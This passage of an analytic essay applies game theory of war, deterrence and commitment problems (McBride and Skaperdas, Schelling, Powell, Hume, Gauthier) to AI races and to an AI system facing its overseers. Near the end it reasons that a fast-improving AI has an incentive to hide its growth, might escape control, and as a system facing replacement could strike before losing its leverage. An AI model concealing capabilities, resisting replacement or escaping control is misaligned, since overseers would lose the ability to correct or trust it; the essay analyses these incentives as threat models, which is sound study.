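McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. The software paired the participants, gave each pair a prize of 100 points, and charged each person 30 points for arms, which the instructions called a "standard fee". Each person then chose to "split" or "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting.

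If both chose to split, each received 20 points per round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round, after arms costs and destruction, and 100 in every later round. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing afterwards. Participants chose only once per match. After each round, the match continued with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which participants knew before choosing. With these payoffs, flipping gives the higher expected score whenever that probability is above 1/3.

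The first session had 12 matches, in which the continuation probability rose from 0 to 0.75. The second had 12 matches, in which it fell from 0.75 to 0, and the third had 24, in which it rose and then fell.

| Chance of another round | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points if both split | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Expected points if either flips | 5 | 55 | 155 |
| Choices to flip, all sessions | 27% | 63% | 66% |
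| Session 1 | 22% | 51% | 73% |
| Session 2 | 35% | 59% | 57% |
| Session 3 | 26% | 71% | 68% |
| Matches settled peacefully | 51% | 13% | 8% |

Each figure for all sessions is based on 384 choices. Because one person could start a fight alone, matches ended peacefully less often than individuals chose peace. About nine in ten matches ended in conflict when another round was possible, compared with about half when it was not.

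Individual behavior broadly fits the prediction. Of the 72 participants, 39 flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, while five never flipped and three always did. Afterwards, 52 participants said a longer expected match had made them more likely to flip, and explained why. Of those 52, 35 had followed the predicted pattern, compared with four of the other 20. McBride and Skaperdas take this to suggest that people who understood the game were more likely to fight when the future mattered.

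The evidence for a steady increase is much weaker. Flipping rose significantly between 0.5 and 0.75 only in the first session. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, an earlier draft on the same data, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) predicted this rise because they assumed that some cautious participants would flip only at the higher probability. The published version makes no prediction about it. Players who care only about their average score should flip at both values, so the equal rates do not contradict the model. But the experiment mainly shows that having any future at all changes how often players flip.

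McBride and Skaperdas took their three probabilities from Pedro Dal Bó's experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation increased as further rounds became more likely. Making further rounds more likely therefore had opposite effects in the two games. However, participants in Dal Bó's games could respond to what their partner had done earlier in a match, while those choosing between splitting and flipping could not. McBride and Skaperdas's experiment therefore shows how people respond when fighting pays better on average, but not whether reciprocity would have prevented the fighting.

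### Could the players disarm?

McBride and Skaperdas's model has the same gap, because it considers only strategies that depend on the current situation, such as who is still in the game, and not on how the players got there. Game theorists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect. The restriction excludes tit for tat and permanent retaliation. A critic can fairly reply that the model leaves out the obvious remedy, which is for both sides to disarm and punish any rearmament. If war is attractive only because peace requires arms, they would then have no reason to fight.

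Some experimental evidence supports the critic. Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, had people divide their effort between producing resources and taking them from others. When the same people interacted repeatedly, some groups managed to stop fighting, often after substantial early conflict. Players first had to make themselves vulnerable and refrain from taking the resources of opponents they had defeated. But the opponents they spared could still respond in later rounds, so the result may not apply when one player can eliminate another.

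In their 2005 paper, McBride and Skaperdas reply that the strategies behind the folk theorem are fragile, partly because after a betrayal both sides would gain by agreeing to drop the punishment. This objection applies equally to the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it does not show that elimination makes any difference. In their 2014 paper, they argue that threats cannot sustain disarmament because an eliminated loser cannot carry them out. This second reply is better, but they do not prove it in a model that allows such threats.

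In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a long future makes an agreement between states easier to enforce but harder to reach, because states that expect to live with the terms for a long time have more reason to hold out for better ones. The harm in his argument comes from delay, not from one state eliminating another.

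Fearon's later paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), models arms directly. In each period, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only up to what Fearon calls a war constraint, the point beyond which further cuts would lead one of them to attack. The states' own choices affect this constraint. When one state arms to deter the other, the spending makes peace less valuable to it, which gives it more reason to attack. The other state then needs more arms to deter it, and that spending makes peace less valuable to the other state too. Fearon thus accepts part of the critic's case, since his states can agree to hold fewer arms than they otherwise would. But complete disarmament may be impossible even if both states are certain of each other's intentions.

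Caro-Burnett and colleagues address the objection more directly, because they allow strategies that depend on the whole history of play. They first leave out elimination, and in that version the critic is right. Two disarmed states are very vulnerable, since even a few weapons guarantee victory against an opponent with none. But the victim can refuse to settle, so the cheat wins only what is left after the fighting. Both states then arm and fight in every later period. If fighting leaves 60 per cent of the resource, this threat sustains complete disarmament whenever w is at least 0.22. Even if war destroys nothing, a w of 2/3 is enough.

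With elimination back in the model, the victim may not survive to carry out this threat, so much depends on what elimination costs. Suppose that the resource is worth 100 points per period, that fighting leaves 60 per cent of it, and that a chance to eliminate the loser comes in one period out of ten. Their formulas then give these limits:

| w | War is unavoidable if elimination costs less than | Complete disarmament is possible if it costs at least |
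|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 197 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 4,501 | 4,960 |

Between the two limits, states can keep the peace only if they arm whenever elimination becomes possible. Just above the lower limit at w = 0.9, each state must spend about 91 points on arms in every such period to protect a resource worth 100. Both limits rise without bound as w approaches 1, just as the cost needed to deter A did in the first example. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also find that both states are sometimes better off fighting than keeping such a heavily armed peace, even when they could sustain it.

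Their formulas, which let players respond to the past, allow an armed peace up to a w of about 0.44 if elimination takes no resources and is possible in every period, and if fighting leaves 60 per cent, as before. McBride and Skaperdas, who exclude such responses, get 0.39 when the two sides choose their own arms. The comparison is rough because the two models divide the resource in different ways, but it suggests that reciprocity adds little when either side could eliminate the other at any time. It adds much more when opportunities are rare or elimination takes a lot of resources.

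The answer to the critic is strong but incomplete. Caro-Burnett and colleagues examine only equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy, so their proof does not rule out a lasting peace on unequal terms. The proof also holds only when elimination is permanent.

Their model also assumes that states choose their arms at the same moment, and that a state that sees its rival has rearmed cannot catch up before the fighting starts. If it could, the rival would no longer be certain to win.

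## When each side fears the other will strike first

In the models discussed so far, players attack because they expect to gain more from fighting than from peace. But two players who prefer peace may still attack if each can eliminate the other and neither is sure the other will wait.

The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could drive two rational players into a fight that neither wanted. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

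### Striking out of fear

Suppose A and B each choose between waiting and striking. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. Each figure is the value of A's whole future, so there are no later rounds to add.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **A strikes** | 2.5 | 1 |

Each side does best to wait if it is sure the other will wait, and to strike if it is sure the other will strike. So, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this game has two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both strike.

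Let p be the chance that B strikes. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − p) to A, and striking is worth 2.5(1 − p) + p. Waiting is at least as good if 0.5(1 − p) ≥ p, that is, if p is at most 1/3. A loses only half a point by striking a peaceful opponent but a full point by failing to strike a hostile one, so it may attack even if it thinks B will probably wait.

An attack made from fear of an imminent strike is pre-emptive. A pre-emptive attacker would wait if it knew that the other side would wait, whereas an attacker seeking long-run gain would strike anyway. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, also separate pre-emption from preventive war, which a state starts because it fears that its rival is growing stronger. Reassurance can stop a pre-emptive attack, but if the attacker is after gain, it may only make the victim easier to surprise.

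### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling found that, in a simple model, small suspicions do not grow as each side worries about the other's worries. He supposed that each player has some known chance of striking by accident or irrationally, even when it ought to wait. In the example above, if that chance is 30 per cent for each player, both still choose to wait, although there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one strikes anyway. If the chance rises to 35 per cent for B alone, A does better to strike. B can work this out and strikes too, so war becomes certain.

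Small risks can add up over many turns. A 2 per cent chance of an irrational strike on each turn comes to about 33 per cent over 20 turns. Schelling shows that if the total risk over the remaining turns is high enough, whoever moves first will attack at once.

Each side's fear does increase the other's if it makes mistakes more likely. Schelling's burglar and householder may each become more nervous, and so more likely to fire, on seeing the other's nervousness. Military warning systems can have the same effect. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss an attack but more likely to identify a seagull as a bomber. If A fears an attack and makes its system more sensitive, A becomes more likely to attack B by mistake, which gives B a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both might be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither can easily check how much evidence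 the other will require in a crisis. Schelling points out that a player may therefore gain by paying to improve its opponent's warning system.

Baliga and Sjöström describe how fear can also spread without any mistakes. In their model, players don't know each other's motives. A few are aggressors who will strike whatever happens, and the rest want peace but would strike if they expected an attack.

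Suppose we change the example so that a player gets 3.1 for striking a waiting opponent and 1 if both strike. In both cases, we subtract a penalty that only that player knows, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.95.

1. Players with costs below 0.1 strike even if they expect the other to wait. They make up about 11 per cent of players.
2. Given that risk, players with costs up to about 0.19 also do better to strike, which brings the share to about 20 per cent.
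3. The higher risk pushes players with somewhat higher costs to strike, and the share reaches 30 per cent.
4. By the thirteenth step, everyone strikes.

All of these players would prefer mutual waiting to mutual striking. But the result depends on the range of costs. If costs run from 0 to 2, the share of players who strike rises only from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, because too few players are close to the point of striking. Players who would never strike, even if they expected an attack, keep the fear from spreading to everyone.

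Players can also build trust. Baliga and Sjöström show that if aggressors are rare enough, the players with the most to lose from war will risk visibly leaving their forces unmobilized, which signals that they are not about to attack. In some cases, even exchanging friendly messages can help.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how such fears can arise between states that only want to keep what they have. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade.

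The dilemma is worse for states that an attacker could easily destroy. A state that can survive being attacked or cheated can let the other side move first and then respond. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could have been in grave danger by then, so its leaders claimed a right to interfere in neighbouring states.

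It also matters whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis argues that in 1914 both sides in Europe believed the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a decisive lead. They did not believe this about their navies, because mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected the defender, so each navy prepared to defend itself. Trench warfare soon showed that the defence had the advantage on land too, and that the pressure to attack first had come from a mistaken belief.

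As Baliga and Sjöström note, the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand its territory and trade. If he was right, Germany did not act mainly out of fear of being attacked first.

### What the ability to retaliate restores

Now suppose that a player who strikes a waiting opponent can expect a damaging reply, which cuts its payoff from 2.5 to 0.5. Striking a peaceful opponent then leaves it 2.5 points worse off than waiting, instead of half a point. Waiting is best for A if 2.5(1 − p) ≥ p, where p is the chance that B strikes. This holds until p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

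Assured retaliation is the ability to hit back after any first strike. It restores a form of reciprocity, because A's payoff once more depends on how B responds to an attack. This only partly resembles tit for tat, since a nuclear exchange would leave little cooperation to resume.

Retaliatory forces that survive an attack can also reduce what a player loses by waiting. The next table shows the highest probability of attack at which waiting is still a player's best choice. In the bottom row, a player that is struck and then retaliates does as well as if both players had struck at the same time, so it never needs to strike first.

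| Payoff for being struck while waiting | Striking a waiting opponent pays 2.5 | Striking a waiting opponent pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | Any | Any |

Retaliation is assured only if enough of the victim's forces survive the first strike. Schelling compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other but whoever shot first would probably live. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first.

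Schelling drew some unusual conclusions about disarmament from this. One was that larger arsenals on both sides can make a surprise attack harder. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state starts with 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with too few. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling also hoped that neither side would find a reliable way to detect the other's missile submarines, because that would make a surprise attack easier.

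*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike. If the attacker would lose 100 points from retaliation and 1 from striking, victory must be worth at least 12 points when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of preventing retaliation. This minimum rises to 102 points at 50 per cent and 910 at 10 per cent.

These are large numbers, but a fixed, one-time loss may not deter a very patient attacker. To deter one, retaliation has to reduce what the attacker can earn in every later round, or destroy the attacker.

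The victim must also know whom to punish. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, and a mistaken victim may attack an innocent party. Schelling credits the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns with the related worry that a third party could deliberately provoke a war between two others with an attack that each might blame on the other.

Finally, the reply must come before the attacker can destroy the forces that remain. Replying quickly increases the danger of responding to a false alarm, as Schelling's example of warning systems illustrates. Forces that can survive for weeks are safer than forces that a state must launch within minutes, because they give the state time to find out what happened.

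### When an offensive advantage helps

Jervis treats an advantage for the attacker as dangerous. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that a large enough advantage can sometimes leave states better off. They extend Fearon's model of arms and war, in which the loser is eliminated.

When defence has a large advantage, states can keep the peace with few arms. As attack becomes easier, they need more arms to deter each other, until war becomes the only equilibrium. If attack becomes easier still, wars tend to be shorter, and states spend less on preparing for them because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. States are therefore best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off somewhere in the middle.

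In the simplest version of their model, suppose each state has resources worth 1 point per period, w is 0.9, and the states divide an issue worth 0.2 points equally in peace. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the whole issue, gains 0.5 points per period from ruling the loser's territory, loses 0.1 points per period because of the war, and no longer needs arms. If each state must spend 0.1 points per period on arms to keep the peace, peace is worth a total of 10 points to each and war about 8.2. If each must spend 0.4 points, peace is worth 7 and war about 7.9.

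The result depends on averaging the winner's payoff with the loser's. In the second case, the winner receives 15.1 points and the loser 0.6, so a state that expected to lose would much prefer the expensive peace. Bressler and colleagues also advise caution, because governments have often started wars they wrongly expected to win quickly. They add that uniting by agreement would be better than by conquest.

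### Fatal fighting in animals

Animals that could kill each other often settle contests without serious injury. In *The Evolution of Fatal Fighting* (1990), the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar explain the exceptions by comparing the value of the contested resource with the value of the animal's future. Fatal fighting can evolve when a single contest decides most of an animal's lifetime reproduction. Males of some fig wasp species, for example, fight to the death over mates inside the fig where they hatched.

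In this model, a longer future discourages fighting. An animal that kills one rival will usually meet others, so it risks its whole future for one prize. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, the winner also secures every later prize.

Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis is that they attack when they outnumber a victim by enough to run little risk. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled 152 killings by chimpanzees, only 58 of them directly observed and the rest inferred or suspected, and found that attackers outnumbered their victims by a median of eight to one. Critics such as R. Brian Ferguson attribute much of the violence to human disturbance, but Wilson and colleagues found that differences in disturbance did not explain the pattern of killings. An attack by eight chimpanzees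 on one is hard to explain as pre-emption, because the victim poses little immediate threat.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Proposals that apply deterrence to AI mostly concern states competing to build it, not AI systems confronting one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers already deter each other through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project. They have reason to do so whether or not they expect the builder to keep control of the system, because either outcome would put their survival at risk.

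Rivals could begin with espionage and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes or a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project. Datacentres above ground are vulnerable to hypersonic missiles, while underground ones can take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

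MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence mainly in timing. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but if superintelligence would let its owner disable every rival, those rivals could not count on being able to retaliate later. They would have to act before it was built, which would require detecting the project in time and distinguishing it from ordinary commercial AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections and a clearly communicated escalation ladder. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their datacentres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

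The difficulty of telling sabotage from a technical fault is a problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which gives an attacker cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault won't learn that its rivals object to the project. It may also mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that has done nothing.

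*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would become dangerously unstable if states learned to protect their AI projects from sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the AI race, unlike a nuclear standoff, offers no credible second strike. This assumes that the first state to build artificial general intelligence and keep it under control would dominate its rivals completely. MAIM could still work under that assumption, but only if sabotage succeeded in time.

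Even exaggerated fears could be dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the worry that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They note that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, even those directed by a superintelligent system. But states that fear losing their ability to retaliate might be quick to attack in a crisis. States may also find it hard to correct mistaken estimates, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft.

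Some writers are more hopeful about reassurance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, regard the AI race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing makes war and loss of control so likely that rational states would prefer mutual restraint. If governments agree, the race resembles the waiting game above, and credible evidence that a rival has paused would give each a reason to pause too. But if a government thinks winning the race would be better than mutual restraint, the same evidence could encourage it to press ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

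## What rough parity means and how much of it reciprocity needs

The players in the models so far have mostly been equals, but an AI system and the people around it probably would not be. Whether reciprocity continues once one party becomes much stronger than another depends on what kind of equality the parties lose.

### Three kinds of equality

Players can have equal payoffs, equal power to punish each other, or equal vulnerability to elimination.

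Axelrod says that the players' payoffs need not be symmetric for reciprocity to work. Each player's own payoffs must run in the order T, R, P, S, but one player's reward may be far larger than the other's, or of a different kind. For example, a journalist might get another inside story, while the official who supplied it gets favourable coverage of a policy. If we multiply A's payoffs by 1,000, A still does best to cooperate with a permanent retaliator when w is at least 0.5, because only the ratios between A's own payoffs affect that threshold.

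Power to punish is how much one player can harm the other by ending cooperation. It is often very unequal. A supermarket chain may bankrupt a small farm by no longer buying from it, while the farm can only inconvenience the chain by stopping its deliveries.

Rough parity requires that each player can impose a loss that the other cannot prevent. A small state with a few well-hidden nuclear missiles is in rough parity with a superpower, even though it is poorer and weaker in almost every other way. Schelling's two gunfighters are equal but not in rough parity, because whoever shoots first can stop the other from shooting back. Equal vulnerability to elimination can therefore make cooperation harder, since it gives each player a reason to strike first.

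### How little punishment is enough

Suppose that A can gain g points by defecting once, and that B can then make A lose d points in every later round. The first loss comes one round after the gain, so the losses are worth wd + w²d + …, or wd/(1 − w) in total. A does best to hold back if this is at least g, which gives

d ≥ g(1 − w)/w.

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, g is T − R, or 2 points. The table shows how large d must then be. The last column assumes that A can recover from B's punishment after ten rounds.

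| w | Loss needed per round, if permanent | Loss needed per round, if it lasts ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

A player in the ordinary game can lower a defector's payoff by R − P, which is also 2 points per round. At w = 0.9, a ninth of that is enough to deter defection. A weak player can deter a more patient opponent more easily, but patience helps much less if the punishment wears off.

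B must also be willing to punish. In the ordinary game it is, because defecting is B's best reply to a defector. But if B can punish A only by ruining itself, A may doubt that B would do it.

A small d also limits what B can ask for. If A gets 3 points per round from cooperating and would get 2.78 without B's cooperation, A will not give up more than 0.22 points per round to keep it. Reciprocity can therefore survive great inequality on terms that are very bad for the weaker side.

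When d is zero, no value of w is high enough to sustain reciprocity. A might reduce d to zero by finding a substitute for what B supplies, protecting itself against anything B could do, or eliminating B. So the size of the gap between the players matters much less than whether the stronger player can remove the weaker one's last means of causing it a loss.

### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

Thomas Hobbes based his political theory on equal vulnerability. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. He thought this equality led to conflict. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so they compete, and since nobody is strong enough to be safe, each has a reason to attack first. Baliga and Sjöström call the spread of fear in their model the "Hobbesian trap", after this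 argument.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign too powerful for anyone to resist. John Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that this was like protecting oneself from polecats and foxes by agreeing to be eaten by lions. Hobbes's subjects stop fearing one another, but they give up almost all their power to punish the sovereign. Hobbes's premise of rough equality may also hold only for human beings, who all have to sleep. An AI system that runs in several datacentres might have no comparable weakness.

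In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property against our will.

Many philosophers reject this conclusion. Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), argues that a being's claim to justice can rest on its needs or capacities instead of its power to help or harm others. Buchanan may well be right about what we owe the powerless, but Hume could still be right that self-interest alone would not protect them. Their only protection would be the stronger side's concern for them, which is already included in the stronger side's payoffs.

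Hume's own example suggests that a stronger party may also underestimate d and attack someone who can retaliate. He wrote that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over "Indians", imagined themselves in the position described above and abandoned all restraints of justice and even humanity. But many of the peoples they attacked fought back.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) analyzes what bargain unequal, self-interested people would accept. Suppose A can produce 4 points per round alone, B can produce 1, and together they can produce 7. Cooperation adds 2 points. If the players can divide points freely, Gauthier's principle gives each half the gain, so A gets 5 points and B gets 2.

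Suppose A can also take 0.8 points from B by force. If the players bargain from 4.8 and 0.2 instead of 4 and 1, A gets 5.8 points and B gets 1.2. Gauthier rules out this bargain because he does not let players start from what they have gained by making others worse off. He argues that B would have no reason to keep such a bargain once A stopped coercing B.

But A may not have to stop coercing B. If coercion takes few resources and B cannot resist it, a self-interested A does better with 5.8 points than with 5. Gauthier's argument works best when coercion takes many resources, which usually means that the weaker side can still impose a loss. He accepts that beings with nothing to offer in return fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

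### Experiments on unequal players

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, tested how unequal players can be before reciprocity stops sustaining cooperation. In each round of their game, two players each receive an endowment of points and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, then splits the pot equally. If a player with a productivity of 1.6 contributes one point, each player gets 0.8, so the contributor loses 0.2 points but the pair gains 0.6.

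The researchers recruited 436 people online, paired them anonymously, and assigned each pair at random to one of five versions of the game. Everyone knew both players' endowments and productivities. Each game had at least 20 rounds, and 203 pairs finished. The fourth column of the table applies the researchers' condition for full cooperation to each version.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest w for full cooperation | Rounds in which both gave everything |
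|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | None | 16% |

Inequality alone did not prevent cooperation. Pairs in which one player was both richer and more productive cooperated about as often as equal pairs, and they produced the largest gains of any version. Most of the richer players matched the fraction their partner gave, even though this meant contributing three times as many points.

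Cooperation was rarest when the richer player was less productive. That player gets 72.5 points per round if both contribute everything and 75 if neither contributes. Its partner therefore cannot punish it by ending full cooperation, however long the game lasts.

Some of these pairs settled on a smaller exchange. In about 12 per cent of rounds, both players contributed 25 points, which was everything the poorer player had but only a third of the richer player's endowment. This gave the richer player 90 points and the poorer one 40. The richer player would now lose 15 points per round if the exchange ended, so reciprocity can sustain it.

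In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) extend the model to groups of any size. They distinguish the distribution of endowments that supports full cooperation at the lowest w from the one that produces the most points. With two players whose productivities are 1.9 and 1.3, the first distribution gives the more productive player about 69 per cent of the total endowment. At w = 0.9, the second gives that player about 92 per cent, and full cooperation is still an equilibrium. The more productive player loses only 0.05 points for each point it contributes, so even a much poorer partner can keep it contributing.

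The result is less favourable when productivities are equal. If both are 1.6 and w is 0.9, full cooperation is possible only if neither player has more than about 78 per cent of the total. In simulations by Hübner and colleagues, players who often made mistakes also did better with a more equal distribution than the one that would earn the most points without mistakes.

These results support the claim that a weak player can have enough power to punish. But no player in these games could eliminate a partner or take its endowment, so the results do not show that a much stronger player would leave a weaker one with that power.

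### When the balance of power is shifting

A player's power to punish may also be temporary. Powell (2006) works out when a shift in power creates a commitment problem serious enough to cause war. The rising side can promise the declining side a generous share, but it will have reason to break that promise once it is stronger.

Suppose two sides divide a resource worth 1 point per round. If they fight, the winner controls the resource from then on, but the war destroys a fraction k of its value. One side is declining. It would win a war now with probability p, but a war in any later round with a lower probability p′.

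1. If the declining side attacks now, it expects an average of p(1 − k) per round.
2. If it waits, the most the rising side can give it now is this round's whole resource. In an average that weights later rounds by w, this round counts for 1 − w.
3. If the rising side then offers it no more than it could win by fighting, the declining side gets p′(1 − k) in each later round. Those rounds together count for w.

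The declining side therefore attacks if

p(1 − k) > (1 − w) + wp′(1 − k).

With w = 0.9, k = 0.1 and p = 0.6, an immediate war is worth 0.54. If p′ is 0.1, waiting is worth only 0.18, so the declining side attacks. If p′ is 0.55, waiting is worth about 0.546, so it holds back.

In Powell's own version, the declining side does better because it makes the offers in later rounds and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Waiting is then worth 0.27 if p′ is 0.1 and 0.64 if p′ is 0.55, so the declining side still makes the same choices. The next table shows how far its chance of winning must fall before it attacks, depending on which side keeps the savings.

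| w | Attacks if p′ is below, when the rising side keeps the savings | Attacks if p′ is below, when the declining side keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | Never attacks |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Patience again makes war more likely. By keeping the peace, the declining side gives up its best chance of winning in return for one good round, which a patient player values little.

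The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten equal steps, one per round, it never does better by attacking, whichever side keeps the savings from not fighting. This is because the rising side can offer enough in each round to make up for that round's small loss of power. Powell's general condition is that peace breaks down when the shift in a single round is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

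Slow change keeps the peace but does not protect the declining side's share. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If power changes smoothly with territory, they never fight. One state takes a little more each time, as much as the other will accept without fighting. When concessions make an opponent stronger, Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave. They note that a state in this trap may prefer to fight if its opponent cannot commit to staying peaceful.

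Powell applies the same reasoning to surprise attack. Suppose two otherwise equal states each have a 60 per cent chance of winning if they strike first and 40 per cent if the other does, and that war again destroys a tenth of the resource. Each can expect 54 per cent of the resource from attacking first, and no peaceful division can give both that much. A state that passes up its chance to strike gives its opponent the advantage, which has the same effect as a sudden shift in power.

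Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory explains why a war starts but not how fighting solves the commitment problem and allows peace to return. The simplest way for fighting to solve it is to eliminate a rival permanently, because the rival can then no longer break a promise. If the loser survives and can recover, the winner may soon face the same problem again.

### Testing the commitment problem

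Historians have trouble testing the theory because they can rarely measure how much a past leader valued the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, therefore tested it in the laboratory. In the game, one player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other either accepted or triggered a costly lottery that gave the winner all of it. The players' chances of winning the lottery changed over time, and the experimenter set how likely the game was to continue.

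Bargaining ended in the costly lottery more often when further rounds were more likely. The effect was particularly clear once participants had experience with the game, which suggests that confusion about the rules did not cause it. Together with McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, this result is fairly good evidence that people respond to a long future by fighting when the payoffs favour it. But the experiments fixed the shift in power in advance, so they cannot show whether people would find ways to slow or prevent such a shift.

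Real leaders are also less certain about the future than players who know the odds. Tingley quotes Bismarck, who came to think that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death". Doubt about whether the decline will happen weakens the case for attacking, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, suppose the declining side's chance of winning may either fall from 0.6 to 0.1 or stay at 0.6. It should still attack if the probability of the fall is above about 11 per cent, or 34 per cent if it would keep the savings from peace.

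### Cooperating with a party that is growing fast

Reciprocity can work between a weak party and a strong one, but it is harder to sustain when everyone knows that one of them is about to lose its power to punish. Suppose B will lose this power on a known date, and A will then exploit B regardless of what happened before. That date works like a known last round, so cooperation unravels from there back to the start.

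An uncertain date does less damage to cooperation than a known one. If B has a fixed chance of losing its power after each round, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation as long as w multiplied by the chance of keeping that power is at least 0.5. At w = 0.9, that chance must be at least 56 per cent per round. A would then cooperate in every round until B lost its power, and would exploit B from then on. B could not tell from A's earlier cooperation that this would happen.

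This puts pressure on people to restrict a rapidly improving AI system or shut it down early. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to hide how fast it is improving. A system that could copy itself might shift the balance of power much faster than any state can arm. Its owners might also make promises on its behalf that they could not keep if it later escaped their control.

The AI system could also be the declining side. The most capable system today may expect its developers to replace it, or a rival's system to overtake it. If it has goals that extend beyond its replacement, and some chance of securing them now, it faces the choice in Powell's model. A modest but lasting guarantee might do more to keep it cooperative than a large reward today, if it had reason to believe that people would honour the guarantee once it could no longer punish them.

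## What copying does to punishment, identity and numbers

Unlike the states, firms and animals in the earlier models, an AI system may be able to make exact working copies of itself. Copies make a system harder to eliminate, which can restore the threat of retaliation. But they also make it harder to know whom to punish, and they let a system gain strength faster than its rivals can respond. Copies may also cooperate with one another even when they never expect to meet again, possibly at the expense of everyone else.

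### Backups and elimination

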